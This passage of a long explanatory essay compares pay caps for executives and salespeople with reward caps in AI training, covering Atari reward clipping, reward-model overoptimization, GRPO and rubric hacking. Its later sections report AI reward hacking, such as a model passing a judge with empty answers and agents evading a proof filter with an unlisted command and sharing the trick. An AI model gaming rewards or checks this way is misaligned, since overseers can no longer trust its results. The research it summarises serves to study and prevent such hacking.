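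Moving to an exempt company is worthwhile only if it pays more, and in Israel the limit may have lowered pay at exempt companies too. Graham Rozen's 2026 paper looked at chief executives and chairpersons of listed companies that the law didn't cover. For those who had earned more than 2.5 million shekels, pay fell by about 9% in 2017 and 21% by 2019, relative to those who had earned less. The paper suggests that these companies no longer had to compete with high pay at banks, and that boards began to treat 2.5 million as a benchmark. If so, the leakage rate between companies was negative, because pay fell at both covered and exempt companies.

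As in Albuquerque and colleagues' study of US tax deductions, part of the fall may only be high pay drifting back towards the average. Graham Rozen's placebo test can't rule this out because it compares 2013–2014 with 2015–2016, which are mostly the same years the paper used to identify high earners. The high earners' unadjusted average pay had also recovered by 2019.

Of the three limits, only Israel's covered nearly every form of pay. It also had the clearest fall in reported pay and the least sign of companies replacing lost pay in another form. This supports broad limits, but it is a single case with 20 listed firms under close financial supervision. The American companies could escape their limit through repayment, which Israeli banks could not do, and executives at Chinese state firms seem to have had easier access to company money. Israel's broad limit might have achieved much less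 if banks had been able to buy an exemption or if firms had been supervised as loosely as those in China.

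## What do people do when their own reward has a ceiling?

Banks and boards can rewrite a contract when a cap gets in their way, but most employees don't set their own bonus plans, so they can change only how they work.

Executive bonus plans typically pay no bonus below a minimum level of performance, according to *Recognition Rules and Compensation* (Bonham, 2019). Above that threshold the bonus rises with performance, and in many plans it stops rising once it reaches a maximum.

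A manager might get a bonus of 1% of any profit between $100 million and $200 million. If profit is $90 million, another million adds nothing to the bonus. At $150 million, it adds $10,000. At $210 million, it adds nothing because the manager already has the maximum bonus of $1 million. Some plans also pay a lump sum at the threshold, which makes the last bit of performance needed to reach it worth far more than any other.

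People at the ceiling can respond in three ways. They can stop or ease off until the next bonus period. They can shift results into that period, when extra results will pay again. Or they can switch to another activity, which their employer may or may not want. Stopping reduces the employer's total results, while shifting mostly delays them.

### Stopping near the ceiling

The best-known field evidence on stopping comes from a US contact-lens manufacturer that Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair studied. *Homogenous Contracts for Heterogeneous Agents* (Daljord, Misra and Nair, 2015) describes the company's old pay plan. Each salesperson had a salary, a territory and a quarterly sales quota, and earned commission only on sales between the quota and a ceiling. The sales count restarted at zero every quarter, and the company could change a person's quota based on their sales in the previous quarter.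 It could count their visits to doctors, but it couldn't see how hard they promoted the lenses during those visits.

Misra and Nair inferred effort from the pattern of sales. Demand for contact lenses hardly varies with the seasons, and the salespeople had no control over prices, so a change in someone's sales during a quarter probably reflected a change in effort. In their model, each salesperson plans ahead and weighs future commission against the effort of working. This implies that people ease off when they are too far below the quota to reach it, or when they are close to the ceiling. The salespeople did both, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Your Sales Force Needs Smarter Incentives*, and their distance from the quota or ceiling predicted their sales for the rest of the quarter well.

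The model also predicted that the company would make more profit without quotas. At the start of 2009 the company adopted a modified version of the researchers' proposal, which removed both the quotas and the ceiling. Rigoglioso (2011) reported for Stanford's business school that revenue rose by 9%, or about $1 million a month. This suggests that the old plan had lost some sales as well as delaying others, because holding orders back until the next quarter would hardly have changed revenue over a whole year.

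It is much less clear how much of the 9% came from removing the ceiling. The quotas ended at the same time, and Nair's explanation of the result concentrates on them. Quotas that rise after a good quarter give people a reason to hold back well before they reach any ceiling, and the ceiling mattered only to those who sold enough to come near it. The 9% is also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have affected it, though the 2009 recession more likely hid part of the gain than produced it. A cleaner test would keep the quotas everywhere and remove the ceiling in half of the territories. The laboratory experiments on bankers' bonuses did isolate the effect of a cap, which seemed to reduce effort.

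### Moving profit into another year

When bonuses are capped each year, a manager who has reached the cap can gain by moving extra profit into the next year, where it can count toward another bonus. Accounting rules allow some of this because reported profit differs from the cash a company takes in, and the difference is called accruals. For example, when a company writes down the value of unsold stock, its profit falls although no cash leaves the company.

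Suppose the manager with the 1% bonus expects profits of $230 million this year and $180 million next year, before subtracting a $30 million loss in the value of some old stock. The manager has some discretion over which year to record the loss in.

| | Reported profit, years 1 and 2 | Bonuses with the ceiling | Bonuses without the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recorded in year 2 | $230m and $150m | $1.0m + $0.5m = $1.5m | $1.3m + $0.5m = $1.8m |
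| Loss recorded in year 1 | $200m and $180m | $1.0m + $0.8m = $1.8m | $1.0m + $0.8m = $1.8m |

With the ceiling, the manager earns $300,000 more by recording the loss in year 1, where it only cancels profit that would have earned no bonus. The company's profit over the two years is $380 million either way. The ceiling takes $300,000 off the first bonus and the manager recovers all of it in the second, so the leakage rate is one. Without a ceiling, the manager gains nothing from the choice of year.

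A very bad year creates a similar temptation. If profit in year 1 were only $60 million, the manager would get no bonus whatever happened, and would again do best to record the loss at once, which accountants call taking a bath.

*The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy, 1984) looked for both patterns in records from 1930 to 1980 for 94 of the largest US industrial companies. Thirty of them had bonus plans with a ceiling as well as a threshold. Accruals from changes in inventory added to profit 80% of the time in years when extra profit still raised the bonus, compared with 69% in years above the ceiling and 59% in years below the threshold.

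Some of this could happen without any decision by the manager, because an unexpected jump in demand brings in cash and reduces inventory, which lowers inventory accruals. Healy therefore compared companies above their ceiling with companies that had similar cash flows but no ceiling. Accruals were lower at the companies with a ceiling in nine of the ten groups he compared. In years when those companies were below their ceiling, their accruals were higher than the others' in nine of ten groups. This is what one would expect if managers were moving profit from years when it didn't raise their pay to years when it did.

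In one test, contrary to the theory, Healy found that companies' voluntary changes of accounting method, such as a new way of calculating depreciation, did not follow the bonus incentives. He suggests that managers find it easier to adjust individual accruals, because a company can hardly switch methods back and forth every year.

Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan repeated Healy's study in 1995 with confidential data on executives' bonuses. They confirmed that managers lowered reported profit when their bonus was at its maximum. But they found no sign that managers lowered profit further when it was already below the bonus threshold, and concluded that Healy's method had probably produced his finding that they did. Healy had identified the below-threshold years by reported profit, which includes accruals, so years with large negative accruals were more likely to fall in that group, a bias he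 had acknowledged.

The conference paper *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* describes the later evidence as mixed. Also in 1995, Gaver and colleagues found the opposite of Healy's pattern, and their results fit a different motive, smoothing profits from year to year. A manager who wants smooth profits will raise them in a bad year instead of lowering them further, but will hold some back in a very good year, as a manager at a bonus ceiling would. Healy's comparison with companies that had no ceiling is therefore the best reason to think the ceiling matters, because managers who only wanted smooth profits would behave the same way in both groups.

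This shifting resembles executives cashing in stock options before a tax rise, except that the manager also distorts what shareholders learn about the company. The direct harm may be small if the manager only changes when the company records a loss. But Healy's examples of discretion also include delaying deliveries at the end of the year, which could lose the company customers.

### Switching to another activity

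Sales staff at a large pharmaceutical company in an emerging market divided their time between pharmacies and doctors. A pharmacy visit could produce an immediate order that counted towards the salesperson's pay. A visit to a doctor built a preference for the company's brands, but it brought little immediate credit because pharmacists could legally substitute an equivalent drug. The company wanted both, so it set a minimum number of doctor visits.

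Until October 2008, the company paid salespeople who met their quarterly quota a flat bonus of 2.5% of that quota. Further sales earned nothing, so the plan in effect capped their pay once they reached the quota. Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) persuaded the company to replace the bonus with an 8.33% commission on all sales above a new quota, set 30% lower. Anyone who exactly met the old quota would earn the same under either plan, because 8.33% of the last 30% of that quota equals the old bonus. They then compared 18 months under each plan in 458 sales territories.

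Once salespeople had met their quota, those on the flat bonus were much more willing to do work that did not directly raise their pay. In Kishore and colleagues' model, this happens because another pharmacy order earns nothing for salespeople who already have the bonus, so they lose nothing by visiting doctors instead. Under the commission, every pharmacy order raises their pay, so they neglect the doctors. The bonus moved effort in the helpful way that Holmstrom and Milgrom had in mind, but this depended on the salespeople having a fixed working day and other useful work to fill it.

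Sales per person were also about 24% higher under the commission than under the flat bonus. Salespeople on both plans delayed sales when they were unlikely to meet the quota and brought sales forward when they were close to it, but those on the flat bonus did this more. The model also predicts that people on a flat bonus will save further sales for the next quarter once they have met the quota.

However, the 24% gain doesn't measure the effect of removing a ceiling, because much of it probably came from the lower quota. The gain was largest among the least productive salespeople, many of whom would have missed the old quota. There was also no control group, and the market was growing quickly, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for that growth. Short-term sales also don't show what the company later lost by neglecting doctors.

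Managers can also try to raise the ceiling. Gulf Oil's 1980 plan limited the bonus pool to 10% of the dividends the company paid, so an extra $10 million of dividends raised the limit by $1 million. Healy points out that this gives managers at the ceiling a reason to pay out more cash, which would offset a tendency to keep too much of it in the company. Israel's limit on executive pay similarly rose with the wages of the lowest-paid workers.

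### Working harder or gambling

People can also keep the same task and change how they do it. *Performance thresholds, effort and risk-taking* (Campos-Mercade, Currarini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,092 people in the UK. Participants chose how many tedious tasks to do, up to 100, at 10 pence each. Each task, counting the zeros in a grid, took about 25 seconds. In some rounds they would get an extra £3 if their pay for the tasks reached £2, £4, £8 or £10. In some they could also swap the certain 10 pence for a gamble with an even chance of 20 pence per task or a much smaller amount, between nothing and 5 pence. The computer then picked one round at random, and participants did the work they had chosen for it.

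Someone who wanted to reach £8 could do 80 tasks at the certain rate, or do 40 and have an even chance of getting there. The theory behind the experiment predicts that people will play safe if they can reach the threshold without too much extra work, and gamble instead of working more if they can't.

Before collecting the data, the researchers publicly registered a plan to focus on people who would do between 40 and 80 tasks without a bonus. For the 201 people in this group, the £2 and £4 thresholds were easy and the other two were hard.

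| | Tasks chosen, compared with no threshold | Share choosing the gamble, compared with no threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Easy thresholds | 5.0 fewer | No significant change |
| Hard thresholds | 3.6 more | Up 8.6 percentage points |

The hard thresholds increased both effort and gambling. In the wider sample, participants chose more tasks for the two hardest thresholds when they could not gamble, so some of them were using risk to avoid work. A threshold of 20 or 40 tasks increased effort among people who would otherwise have done fewer than 20 tasks, but reduced it among those who would have done 60 or more.

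This experiment had no ceiling, and every task above the threshold still paid, so a ceiling cannot explain the drop in effort at easy thresholds. Campos-Mercade and colleagues attribute the drop to an income effect, in which people who are sure of an extra £3 feel less need to earn more. A similar effect could make salespeople slow down after a good quarter even if their plan had no ceiling, which is another reason to be careful with the contact-lens evidence. The increase in gambling fits the earlier finding that a cap on bankers' bonuses loses much of its effect if the bank also sets a high target.

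### The case for a straight line

Jensen (2003) argued in *Paying People to Lie* that companies should stop tying pay to targets. When a company sets its budget, managers who will be paid for beating it have reason to understate what they can achieve. The company then loses honest information it needs to coordinate its departments. Later, the same managers manipulate their results to hit the target. Jensen proposed paying people in direct proportion to results, with no threshold, lump sum or ceiling.

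A bonus that rises in a straight line with profit solves the timing problem. If the manager in the two-year example earned 1% of all profit, the two bonuses would add up to $3.8 million whichever year the loss fell in. The company could cut the salary or the percentage to keep the total cost the same. The manager would also have no reason to argue for a low target, because the target would no longer affect the bonus.

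But straight-line pay still rewards people for inventing results. A fundraiser who earns a commission on pledges and reports them to the charity gets as much for a made-up pledge as for a real one, no matter how many they have already reported. A ceiling limits that gain. If true profit is $180 million and the manager invents another $50 million, the capped plan pays the manager an extra $200,000. With the same threshold and percentage but no ceiling, it would pay an extra $500,000.

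Straight-line pay seems to have a second drawback, since the pharmaceutical company's salespeople neglected doctors more when they earned money for every extra order. It therefore suits work where the measured results are hard to fake and cover most of what the employer wants. Where people can invent results, or where important work goes unmeasured, a ceiling may be worthwhile even if it reduces effort somewhat and leads people to report some profit in the wrong year.

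## What does a capped reward do to an AI model in training?

Employees can respond to a cap on pay by working less hard, because work takes effort. A program learning to play a video game usually has no such reason to do less. It takes an action at every step whatever the reward, so a cap can change only which actions it learns to take.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an early case of capped rewards, in which neural networks learned seven Atari games by trial and error. During training, the researchers counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1. This let them use the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) for all seven games, even though scores vary greatly between them. They warned that it could also hurt performance, because the program could no longer distinguish large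 rewards from small ones. Later programs similarly clipped each reward to between −1 and 1.

Clipping limits each reward but not the total. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts for no more than a pellet. Suppose the program has time either to eat 12 pellets worth 25 points each or to catch one 1,600-point ghost. The pellets bring only 300 points, but their clipped rewards add up to 12 and the ghost's is 1, so training favors the pellets. A firm that capped the commission on each sale would likewise encourage its staff to make many small sales.

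In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) trained programs on 57 games, replacing clipping with a method called Pop-Art. Pop-Art continually rescales the values the network has to predict but keeps large rewards larger than small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, the program trained with clipping had no preference for ghosts over pellets and scored 2,711, while the one trained with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts and scored 4,964.

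In Time Pilot, however, the clipped program did better, with 8,339 points against 4,870. The unclipped program learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and moved the game to the next level. The clipped program shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more in the long run. Both programs gave little weight to rewards more than about a dozen seconds away, which van Hasselt and colleagues suggest is one reason pursuing the mothership led to a lower score.

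In both games, the cap shifted the program's effort from getting larger rewards to getting more frequent ones. Across all 57 games, the cap made little difference to the typical result. The unclipped program did at least as well in 32, and the median difference was 0.4%. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), many Atari games happen to be designed so that collecting many rewards of any size works well.

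The 2016 comparison both removed clipping and added rescaling. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) tests these changes separately in a single program that learned all 57 games. With rescaling, its median score was 110% of a human player's when rewards were clipped and 101% when they weren't. A similar program without rescaling barely reached 60% with clipping and scored close to 0% without it. Clipping therefore helped mainly by keeping learning stable, and rescaling could provide most of that stability without hiding the size of rewards.

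### Why developers cap language-model rewards

Unlike the score in a game, which is exact, a reward model's score is only an estimate of what people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is trained hard against such an estimate. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimized language models against the smaller models. As the smaller models' scores kept rising, the large model's score, which stood for true quality, first rose and then fell.

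A cap helps with some errors in the reward model but not with others. Suppose the score is true quality plus random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. For an answer with a given score, the expected true quality is then

average quality + (score − average score) × V_quality / (V_quality + V_noise)

where V stands for variance. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer, so a cap would only throw away information.

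Noise of this kind can't explain the fall in true quality, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep adding points for length well after it stops helping. Extreme scores are more likely to reflect errors like this, and a cap removes the extra reward for reaching them.

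More training data makes the reward model more reliable, but the gains come slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment, with up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that when data is the limiting factor, the achievable improvement in true quality grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would then increase that improvement by only about 40%. This suggests that more data lets a developer raise the ceiling, but not by much.

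### A worked example with four answers

The effect of a cap also depends on how the training method uses the scores. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the reward model scores each one. The method then calculates each answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, and larger advantages have stronger effects.

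Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 10. The first three are honest attempts, and the last gets its high score by exploiting an error in the reward model.

| Treatment of the scores | Answer scoring 1 | Answer scoring 2 | Answer scoring 3 | Exploit scoring 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.28 | 1.70 |
| All divided by 10 | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.28 | 1.70 |
| Capped at 3 | −1.51 | −0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
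| Capped at 2 | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Without a cap, the exploit raises the group average so much that training makes even the best honest answer less likely. With a cap at 3, training makes the best honest answer more likely, but it still reinforces the exploit equally. To make the exploit less likely, the developer would have to push its score below the group average, for example by penalizing that kind of cheating.

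Dividing all the scores by 10 changes nothing, because the average and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. A developer using this method therefore can't weaken an incentive by making every reward smaller, the way an employer can by cutting every commission.

The cap also has to be close to what honest answers can score. A cap at 2 removes the distinction between the second and third answers. A cap can be too high to have any effect. If three honest answers each score 1 and the exploit scores 10, each honest answer has an advantage of −0.58 and the exploit has 1.73. Capping the exploit at 3 does not change these advantages, because when a group contains only two different scores, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. A cap at 1 would make all four scores equal, and the model would learn nothing from the group. A single cap for every prompt may therefore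 be too low for easy questions and too high to have any effect on hard ones.

### Rewards that level off

Instead of cutting scores off at a fixed point, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

Here r is the reward model's score for the new answer, and r_ref is its score for the reference policy's answer to the same prompt. The reward is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the new answer's score rises above the reference score. It can also be read as the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer. In the experiments, these estimates tracked answer quality closely up to about 0.8 and less closely above that.

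Because each answer is compared with a reference answer to the same prompt, the curve adjusts to the prompt's difficulty. It also never becomes completely flat, although at 5 points above the reference, an extra point of score adds less than 3% as much reward as it does at the reference. In the example with four answers, if the reference answer scores 2, the advantages become −1.31, −0.46, 0.39 and 1.38. The honest answers keep their order and training now reinforces the best of them, but it reinforces the exploit more.

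Fu and colleagues tested the curve on Gemma2-2B, a small language model, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older training method. Another AI model compared each trained model's answers with those the model gave before this training. The table shows how often the trained model won after one pass through the data, adjusted for answer length. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
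|---|---|
| Unmodified score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
| Curve that levels off | 70.8% |

The clipped reward probably failed because its ceiling rises with the average score, much as the EU bonus cap rises with a banker's salary. A fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking in a separate test, and lower ceilings worked better.

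When a user asked one model trained with unmodified rewards to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, it praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no comparison.

These win rates don't show how much of the benefit comes from removing the reward for exploits, because a bounded reward also makes PPO training more stable. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. Bounding the reward prevents this, much as clipping did in Atari. GRPO has no critic, and the curve helped less with it. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, the model's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with unmodified rewards and ended near 62% with the curve. Its score kept rising in both cases, so the curve slowed the hacking but did not stop it. Qwen3-4B's win rate did not collapse permanently with either reward,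 and it ended slightly higher without the curve, at 84% compared with 81%.

Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that the curve does little to improve the best version of a model reached during training. Its main advantage is keeping the model good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. They tested models with up to about 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems.

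### What a hard cap loses

A second study compares a hard cap directly with a reward that levels off. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The developer chooses the reward first, as an employer writes a contract, and the model then adapts to it. The two rewards are

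hard cap: min{r, B}

soft threshold: B / (1 + e^−α(r − m))

where B is the largest possible reward, m is a threshold calculated for each prompt, and α sets how sharply the reward rises around the threshold. They applied these rewards while a model was writing, to steer its choice of each next word or part of a word. The model itself did not change, so the results are only indirect evidence about training.

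The hard cap reduced hacking. Strong steering with uncapped rewards raised scores, but GPT-4 rated the steered answers equal to or better than the unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. Caps of 5 and 2 lowered the scores but improved GPT-4's ratings, and no hacking appeared with the cap at 2.

A cap is particularly effective against exploits that the original model rarely produces. Suppose the original model produces an exploit one time in a million, and every other answer scores 0. With the standard KL penalty and β = 1, a score of r multiplies an answer's odds by e^r. A score of 20 would make the exploit almost certain, while a cap at 5 would keep it to about one answer in 6,700. An exploit that the original model produces one time in ten would become the usual answer even with that cap.

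The hard cap gives excellent answers the same reward as good ones. Wang and colleagues blame this for the cap's uneven results with two steering methods. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B on prompts from one dataset.

| Reward | First method (reward-guided search) | Second method (controlled decoding) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Uncapped | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Hard cap | 3.29 | 2.96 |
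| Soft threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

With the second method, the hard cap removed nearly all of the gain from steering. But the gain was measured with scores from the same reward model that did the steering. A cap that stopped the model from exploiting errors in the reward model would also lower those scores, even if the answers improved. In about two-thirds of comparisons, GPT-4 rated answers produced with the soft threshold as good as or better than those produced with the uncapped reward, but it did not rate answers produced with the hard cap.

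Wang and colleagues' theory also complicates their explanation. They prove that, if rewards must lie between 0 and B, the reward that is best for the user gives 0 to every answer below the threshold and B to every answer above it. That reward erases distinctions among good answers too. They use a softer version because the strict one is too sensitive to small differences near the threshold.

The theory suggests that a hard cap may also fail by leaving too little difference between the rewards for good and bad answers. In one example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. Rewards of 1 for the slanted answer and 2 for the neutral one raise the neutral answer's share to only 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%, but a cap can't widen the gap between rewards in this way.

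*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports that a model's final performance depends mainly on how accurate the reward is for high-quality answers, and a hard cap gives those answers the same score. A developer who can make the highest scores more accurate is therefore better off doing that than capping them. A cap makes more sense when the developer can't tell an excellent answer from an exploit.

### Several rewards at once

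Developers often add several rewards together, and capping one of them leaves the model under pressure to raise the others. Suppose one answer earns 6 points for accuracy and 2 for detail, and another earns 3 for accuracy and 4 for detail. The first scores higher, 8 to 7. If the developer caps the accuracy reward at 3, the second scores higher, 7 to 5, and training favours detail at the expense of accuracy.

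In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed constrained training. Fu and colleagues summarize it as limiting optimization to the region where the reward model is reliable. With several rewards, each would need its own limit, because they won't all become unreliable at the same point.

Many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria each worth a fixed number of points. This effectively caps the reward for each criterion, since a model gets no extra points for meeting the same one twice. To earn more, it has to meet more criteria, much as the Atari programs with clipped rewards had to collect more of them.

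*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that reward it for avoiding something carried 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. They were also longer and contained more incorrect claims. These correlations don't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the errors. Checking the criteria more accurately would not necessarily help. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), reviewing work on rubrics, notes that judges using a rubric can prefer trained answers even when judges without one rate them worse overall.

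How a developer adds up the points can matter as much as the criteria. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling a patient to seek emergency care and 1 point each for six minor details. An answer with all six details but no emergency advice scores 6, which beats the 5 for an answer with only the emergency advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this kind of substitution in trained models. Their answers covered more of the rubric but were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on a separate set of physicians' criteria.

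That study addressed the problem by grouping the criteria into broader dimensions and requiring the criteria in each group to be met together, which made answers more appropriate without reducing coverage. A cap on the combined points for minor details could also help. With a limit of 3, the urgent advice would win by 5 to 3, because extra details could no longer make up for missing the emergency. Changing how the points were combined was enough to shift the problem in medicine and dialogue, but in science the wording of the criteria mattered too. The study also tested only single answers, whereas a doctor would often need to ask questions first.

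## When one way of cheating is blocked, does training find another?

A developer who catches a model exploiting an error in its reward usually tries to stop the exploit by penalizing it or repairing the test that let it through. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expected this to work badly as a general method. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose goal makes some action X look best. The programmers dislike X, so they add a penalty they think covers everything like it. But the goal hasn't changed, so the next-best action may be a close variant of X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

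The standard example is an AI told to make people happy. Suppose it plans to do this with a euphoric drug, and the programmers forbid that drug. A slightly different drug would still be attractive for the same reasons. The US limit on tax-deductible salaries had a similar weakness, since it left companies free to pay in stock options.

How much cheating comes back depends on how likely the original model is to produce other exploits. As described above, when the KL penalty has β = 1, a score of r multiplies an answer's odds by e^r. Suppose two exploits, A and B, each score 10 points more than an honest answer. The original model produces A once in 1,000 answers. The developer blocks A by giving it the same score as an honest answer.

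| How often the original model produces B | Stage | Exploit A | Exploit B | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 | Before blocking A | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| Once in 10,000 | After blocking A | Under 0.1% | 69% | 31% |
| Once in 1,000,000 | Before blocking A | 96% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Once in 1,000,000 | After blocking A | 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

The leakage rate is about 0.7 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. How rare the second exploit was before the patch determines whether the patch mostly shifts cheating to that exploit or nearly solves the problem.

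### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a related result about incomplete goals. In their model, the principal wants more of every attribute of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. The attributes draw on limited resources, so beyond some point the AI can raise one only by lowering another. If the AI keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can, it drives the omitted attributes as low as they can go, because any resources they still use could raise the proxy instead. The principal's overall utility can become arbitrarily low if the harm from losing an omitted attribute has no limit.

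In a small example, three attributes share 12 units of resources, and the value of each is the natural logarithm of the units it gets. The proxy counts only the first two attributes.

| Units for each counted attribute | Units for the omitted attribute | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95 | 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

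The last step raises the proxy by about 0.015 and leaves the principal about 2.3 worse off. Most of the damage happens when the proxy can barely rise any further.

Adding the third attribute to the proxy would fix this case completely, but if the proxy also omitted a fourth attribute, the AI would still take resources away from that one. The theorem therefore implies that a partial patch isn't enough if optimization never stops, not that patches make things worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the principal can do better with a reward that refers to the full state of the world, or by updating the proxy over time. Real training runs do stop, and they often involve tasks where work on one dimension of quality also improves another.

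### Blocking an exploit to see what follows

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested patches directly. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, and a second language model judged whether each answer was correct. Some such judges accept a lone bracket, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer.

For each kind of empty answer, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the untrained model gave it by how often the judge accepted it. They called the product "exposure". In all 12 of the main runs where cheating took hold, the model first exploited the kind with the highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

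They then repeated four runs, using a rule to block one pattern in each. In two, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often but that the model had not exploited first. The model exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the model had exploited first. Cheating began only 10 and 20 steps later, in runs of 300 steps, and used a different pattern.

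The conditions favored switching to another exploit, however, because the model had already seen 14 of them and had plenty of alternatives when one was blocked. The original model had given such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers inserted the 14 patterns into its earlier training data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples. Without these examples, no cheating took hold.

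No model learned to cheat when trained against xVerify, a judge that accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems. Cheating also never took hold on easy problems with any of the judges tested. Under GRPO, an accepted exploit gets a smaller advantage on easy problems because many other answers in its group are already correct. Its advantage on hard problems was about 2.6 times as large.

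Patching repeatedly looks less promising. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated a society that closes loopholes as an AI finds them, in five settings that included drug patents and credit cards. Over 100 rounds, the number of loopholes kept growing. Later attempts often scored lower, but many used the same mechanism, reworked to comply with the wording of the latest patch. The AI kept exploiting loopholes unless a patch repaired the reward function.

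The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes another case, in which agents were proving mathematical theorems and a filter rejected proofs that contained any of four forbidden commands. One agent found a command that wasn't on the list and could make an unproven statement count as proved. The platform automatically shared every accepted proof, so other agents came across the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

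Developers can also remove the opportunity to cheat. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which models found and copied leaked solutions in 12.33% of attempts at one set of coding tasks. Those attempts made up 42.84% of rewarded attempts, so training was reinforcing copying nearly as often as real work. The developers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files. After separate repairs to the grading, training remained stable for another 100 steps. That is encouraging, but training can be stable while a model cheats, so this doesn't show that the cheating stopped.

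### Penalizing long answers

Reward models tend to give higher scores to long answers, so many developers penalize length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measured what else changed when they added a length penalty while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used GRPO and subtracted points in proportion to the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer.

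| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on a multiple-choice test | No change | No change |
| Tendency to give in to a user's wrong opinion | No significant change | No significant change |

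The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both shifts. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this happens because penalizing length discourages caveats, and reward models treat answers without caveats as confident.

It is less clear that relocation caused most of the damage. Expressed confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy on trivia fell by 15. The penalty may have reduced accuracy directly, for instance by leaving the model less room to work out an answer. Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix as substitution if another unwanted feature shifts and true quality does not improve, so their classification doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

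They also reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases like this one, and none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. With five of the methods, true quality fell in at least one setting. With twelve others, it rose after optimization, but their developers had not tracked enough other features to tell whether a new bias had appeared. Some of these methods may well have worked. When Lamparth and colleagues retested one of the five that had lowered quality in some setting, it improved quality with four of five reward models.

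A larger benchmark wouldn't settle the question if it only scored a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that successful fixes, substitution and overcorrection can all produce identical results on such a benchmark, even if it includes each answer's true quality. The difference appears only in what the model writes after training against the modified reward, so they recommend doing that training and then measuring at least the length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) of its answers.

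### When agents see each other's cheats

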